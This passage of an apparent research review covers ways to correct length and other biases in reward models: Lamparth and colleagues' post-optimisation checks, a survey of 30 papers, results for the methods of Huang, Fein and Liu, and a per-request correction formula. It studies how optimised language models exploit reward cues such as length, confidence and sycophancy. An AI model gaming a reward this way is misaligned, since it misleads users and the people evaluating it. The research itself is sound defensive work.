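As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose examining what the language model writes after optimisation. Developers would train it once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, or use best-of-N selection as a substitute that needs less compute. They would then measure the true reward and several cues in both sets of answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Since the result depends on the starting model, they should repeat the comparison with a second model from a different family.

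Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to classify the outcome. The proof is short because the measured quantities define the classes. Measuring the true reward is the difficult part. A developer can use an answer key for trivia, but for sleep advice would again need people's choices, expert judgement, considered preferences or results. Checking three cues also does not show whether a fourth has shifted.

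They applied part of this remedy to the subtraction method of Huang and colleagues. On AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. That correlation is calculated over answers to all the prompts together, whereas best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the relation with length was stronger than before.

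A pooled correlation can mislead in this way because some prompts call for longer answers than others. If stories get long answers and high scores while definitions get short answers and low scores, length and score will correlate overall, even when the reward model gives the shorter of any two stories a higher score. Subtracting the overall trend would then favor shorter stories even more.

The correction had mixed effects on the answers selected by best-of-N. The length-controlled win rate fell for two of the reward models and rose for two others, and in one case accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points. In the same kind of test, the method of Fein and colleagues improved the win rate for four of the five reward models.

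Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to certify a success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the reviewers' own new tests. Another 12 measured the trained language model and reported an improvement, but did not report whether other cues had shifted. The remaining 13 did not measure the true reward after optimisation. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the trained model's answers, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment.

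Many of these corrections may have worked well, even where evidence of success is missing. A developer has some reason to use the 12 with a reported improvement. The case for the other 13 rests mainly on the kind of test that the theorem concerns. The reviewers mention an earlier experiment in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest trained language model, so the gap between test scores and results has also appeared in practice.

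### Making the weight depend on the request

All of these corrections are hard to get right, partly because they apply one rule to requests that call for different things. Suppose half of all requests are for explanations, where an extra standard deviation of length makes a response 0.3 points better for the reader, and half are quick questions, where it makes a response 0.3 points worse. The average effect of length is zero, but removing length from the reward would make the reward model misjudge that extra standard deviation by 0.3 points on every request.

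A better correction would compare the reward model with the reference standard separately for each kind of request:

corrected score = r(x, y) − [w(x) − v(x)] × length(y)

Here w(x) is the weight the reward model gives to length on requests like x, and v(x) is the weight the standard supports. The correction changes nothing if the two are equal, and it adds credit for length if readers value length more than w(x) reflects.

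*BIASREDUCER*, a method by Liu and colleagues, is a partial step in this direction because it chooses which cues to suppress for each new dataset. On three tests for bias, it raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The largest gain was on Arena votes in which style apparently conflicted with people's choices. That test can't detect overcorrection because it leaves out the votes where people chose the answer with more style. The method also applies the same edits to every request in a dataset, even though most datasets contain both quick questions and requests for long explanations.

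Correcting the reward differently for different requests takes more data. Researchers could sort requests into kinds and have people, or whichever standard they have chosen, judge counterfactual pairs within each kind. With 100 independent judgements per kind, the share favouring the longer version has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 20 kinds would take 2,000 judgements for length alone. That is affordable, but a kind as broad as "health advice" would still include both someone who wants one thing to try for insomnia tonight and someone who wants to understand it.

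When a user asks for a short answer or a full explanation, a developer doesn't need to work out whether the preference for length is a shortcut or real. When the request doesn't indicate either and there is little evidence about readers, a developer can still use the narrower target of Fein and colleagues and leave the rest of the reward model's preference for length unchanged.
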